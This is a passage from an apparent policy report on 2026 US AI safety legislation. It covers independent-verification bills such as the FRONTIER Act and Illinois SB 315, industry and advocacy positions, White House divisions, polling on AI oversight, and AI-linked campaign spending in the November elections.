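The Business Software Alliance opposed SB 813 two weeks before OpenAI, one of its members, endorsed the bill. The alliance called state designation of verifiers premature and preferred that companies run their own risk-management programs and impact assessments. Yet according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), it supported the June draft of the federal bill, which also relied on licensed verifiers. The draft would have imposed audits on only a few of the alliance's members while freeing all of them from many state laws, which may explain the difference.

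TechNet, another trade group, told Illinois legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. This objection is strong against an adequacy assessment but weaker against the compliance audit in Illinois. NetChoice, which also represents technology companies, objected that audits and data sharing under the federal draft could expose trade secrets.

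Auditors stand to gain from compulsory audits. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the Illinois bill, said developers were widely expected to be able to use the four largest accounting firms (*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*). One of the four, EY, may earn fees from the kind of audit that its own trade group, the Business Software Alliance, resists. Kalkar and colleagues also work for organizations that evaluate AI. Their proposals to extend verification to everyday uses and pay for it from a compulsory fund would create more work for such organizations, which is a reason to check their arguments carefully but not to dismiss them.

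Fathom, a nonprofit that says it has "developed and championed" the IVO model, sponsored SB 813, commissioned polls about the idea and lobbied for it in several states. It had also hoped to become a certifier under the original California bill. Legislators who rely on Fathom for draft language, expert advice and evidence of public support do not have three independent sources.

Fathom's funding offers some reassurance about its independence. In a notice beneath its copy of Politico's *A bicoastal battle brews over AI oversight*, Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no donations from corporations, including frontier labs. That wording does not exclude individual donors who own shares in AI companies, so a list of major donors would be more informative. Fathom has also asked for stronger government powers than the FRONTIER Act contains, which suggests that it is not simply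 speaking for the developers.

### How the June draft became the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft covering topics from teacher training to cybersecurity, on June 4, 2026. Licensed verifiers would have checked the largest developers every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). But most of the argument over the draft was about its three-year freeze on state laws governing how companies develop AI models.

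King recounts that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a bipartisan letter against the freeze. They had their own authority to defend, and many doubted that Congress would use its power well. Senator Jerry McNerney later made that argument for SB 813, saying Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

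Members of both parties in Congress also opposed the draft. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", the Washington Examiner reported. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu of California, said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive talks. The president of the AFL-CIO, the largest union federation, said it would applaud serious regulation of AI, but not if it restricted what states could do, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

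Many of these critics wanted verification. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, said that relying on IVOs was less risky than not relying on them, but still wanted states to keep the lead. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, worried more about enforcement, saying rules would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to apply them. Consumer lawyers also have an interest in keeping people's right to sue. They suffered a setback in Illinois, where legislators specified that SB 315 does not create a private right to sue.

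The sponsors responded by splitting the draft into separate bills. Saxena notes that a single bill might have gone to eight House committees. The sponsors put verification in the FRONTIER Act and narrowed preemption from the development of AI models in general to three subjects related to safety. When they introduced the new bill, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who had backed the draft to improve it, said "that process worked".

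Several critics of the draft preferred the FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called the draft "net-negative as written", but described the Act as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, found it "meaningfully better". The Act's preemption was narrower but had no expiry date, which suggests that the breadth of the draft's preemption had bothered these critics more than its duration.

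The bargain is now under strain. Trahan's November outline would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one, which is close to what the draft's critics wanted in June. But a single national standard was a large part of the bill's appeal to Republicans and developers, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Some Democrats want to go further than Trahan or Obernolte. Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey prefers mandatory government review to private audits alone, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

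### A divided White House

Trump has been publicly hostile to binding rules. In September he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and said the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president". Some of his closest aides disagree. In May his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were unhappy when Sacks persuaded Trump to scrap an order for extended government review of AI models. Trump later signed a weaker version at Wiles and Bessent's urging, Hindustan Times reports.

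The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a compromise between these camps. Its signatories promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but Trump has praised the arrangement as "self-policing" (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The accord also states that it "may make sense to codify these steps" as the technology develops (text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Trump could therefore sign a verification law without reversing himself, though a law based on the accord would probably require only a check of internal controls.

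Sacks now warns that Democrats would use AI legislation for censorship, with regulators refusing to approve models until developers suppressed views the regulators disliked. The FRONTIER Act's assessments would be poorly suited to that because they cover only catastrophic risk. The danger would be greater under a law that gave officials a general power to block releases.

### What the polls measure

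Polls regularly find large majorities for stricter oversight of AI. Hendrix reports the Annenberg result below, Kalkar and colleagues the Quinnipiac and Fathom results, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* the exit poll:

| Sponsor | Question, in paraphrase | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Has the government done too little to regulate AI? | 65% yes, including 53% of Republicans |
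| Quinnipiac University | Should developers have to meet independent safety standards, even if AI develops more slowly? | 86% yes |
| Fathom | What is your impression of IVOs? | 67% positive |
| Fathom | Are IVOs an important first step? | 70% yes |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Will AI do society more harm than good? | Two-thirds of voters said more harm |

Fathom's figures are the only ones about independent verification organizations (IVOs), and they are the weakest evidence. Few Americans can have had an opinion about IVOs before an interviewer described them, so the answers mostly reflect reactions to a short description, and "independent" and "verification" are both attractive words. Fathom also had an interest in the result. The poll shows that the idea does not put people off when they first hear it, but not that they would still support it after hearing opponents' arguments about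 costs, China or trade secrets.

Poll questions are more informative when they include a trade-off. Quinnipiac's question included slower development, and Gallup got a similar result in 2025 when it surveyed about 3,100 adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group. In that survey, 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly.

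But most Americans may see slower development as a benefit rather than a sacrifice. According to Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. Legislators face harder trade-offs, such as whether to shield verified companies from lawsuits or give up state laws in return for a federal one. When Fathom asked Americans about trade-offs, they wanted stronger oversight but resisted key trade-offs, according to an Axios summary that Fathom posts. Support for verification could shrink once it requires a specific trade-off.

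### Campaign money and the November election

Two networks of political groups spent heavily on the 2026 elections. NDTV Profit gives these totals, with two races not yet called:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers include | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic and Dario Amodei |
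| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Winning candidates | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are independent of these groups, but they have close financial ties to them. Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave Leading the Future $25 million, and the company's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive it (Los Angeles Times, *I got crushed*, 2026). Anthropic had supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, part of the rival network, when Scripps News published *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). A legislator might reasonably ask why OpenAI's president funded the other side when the company supports mandatory assessments.

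Leading the Future's better success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Its most direct contest with Public First was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act, while Public First spent $15 million to support him. Bores lost despite Public First's larger spending, and other state legislators may have noticed that sponsoring an AI law can draw heavy spending against them.

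Leading the Future also supported Obernolte in his June primary, as Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) reports. The group praised his leadership on AI and innovation. Its support came before he released the discussion draft, so it does not show that the group favors mandatory verification.

Both networks became more cautious as the general election approached. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis described in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). In September, Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million (*So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, Daily Caller News Foundation).

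Democrats then won both chambers of Congress. The new House members include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. In the exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. But the question combined two issues, and some people who voted against a data center were thinking about their electric bills, so the result is weak evidence of a mandate for any particular safety law, let alone for IVOs.

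If every Democrat supported a verification bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Wiblin suggests attaching AI provisions to bills that a president can't easily veto, such as the annual defense bill, although he doubts this would be enough for strict rules. Democrats took full control of six more states in November, so the next audit requirement may come from a state.
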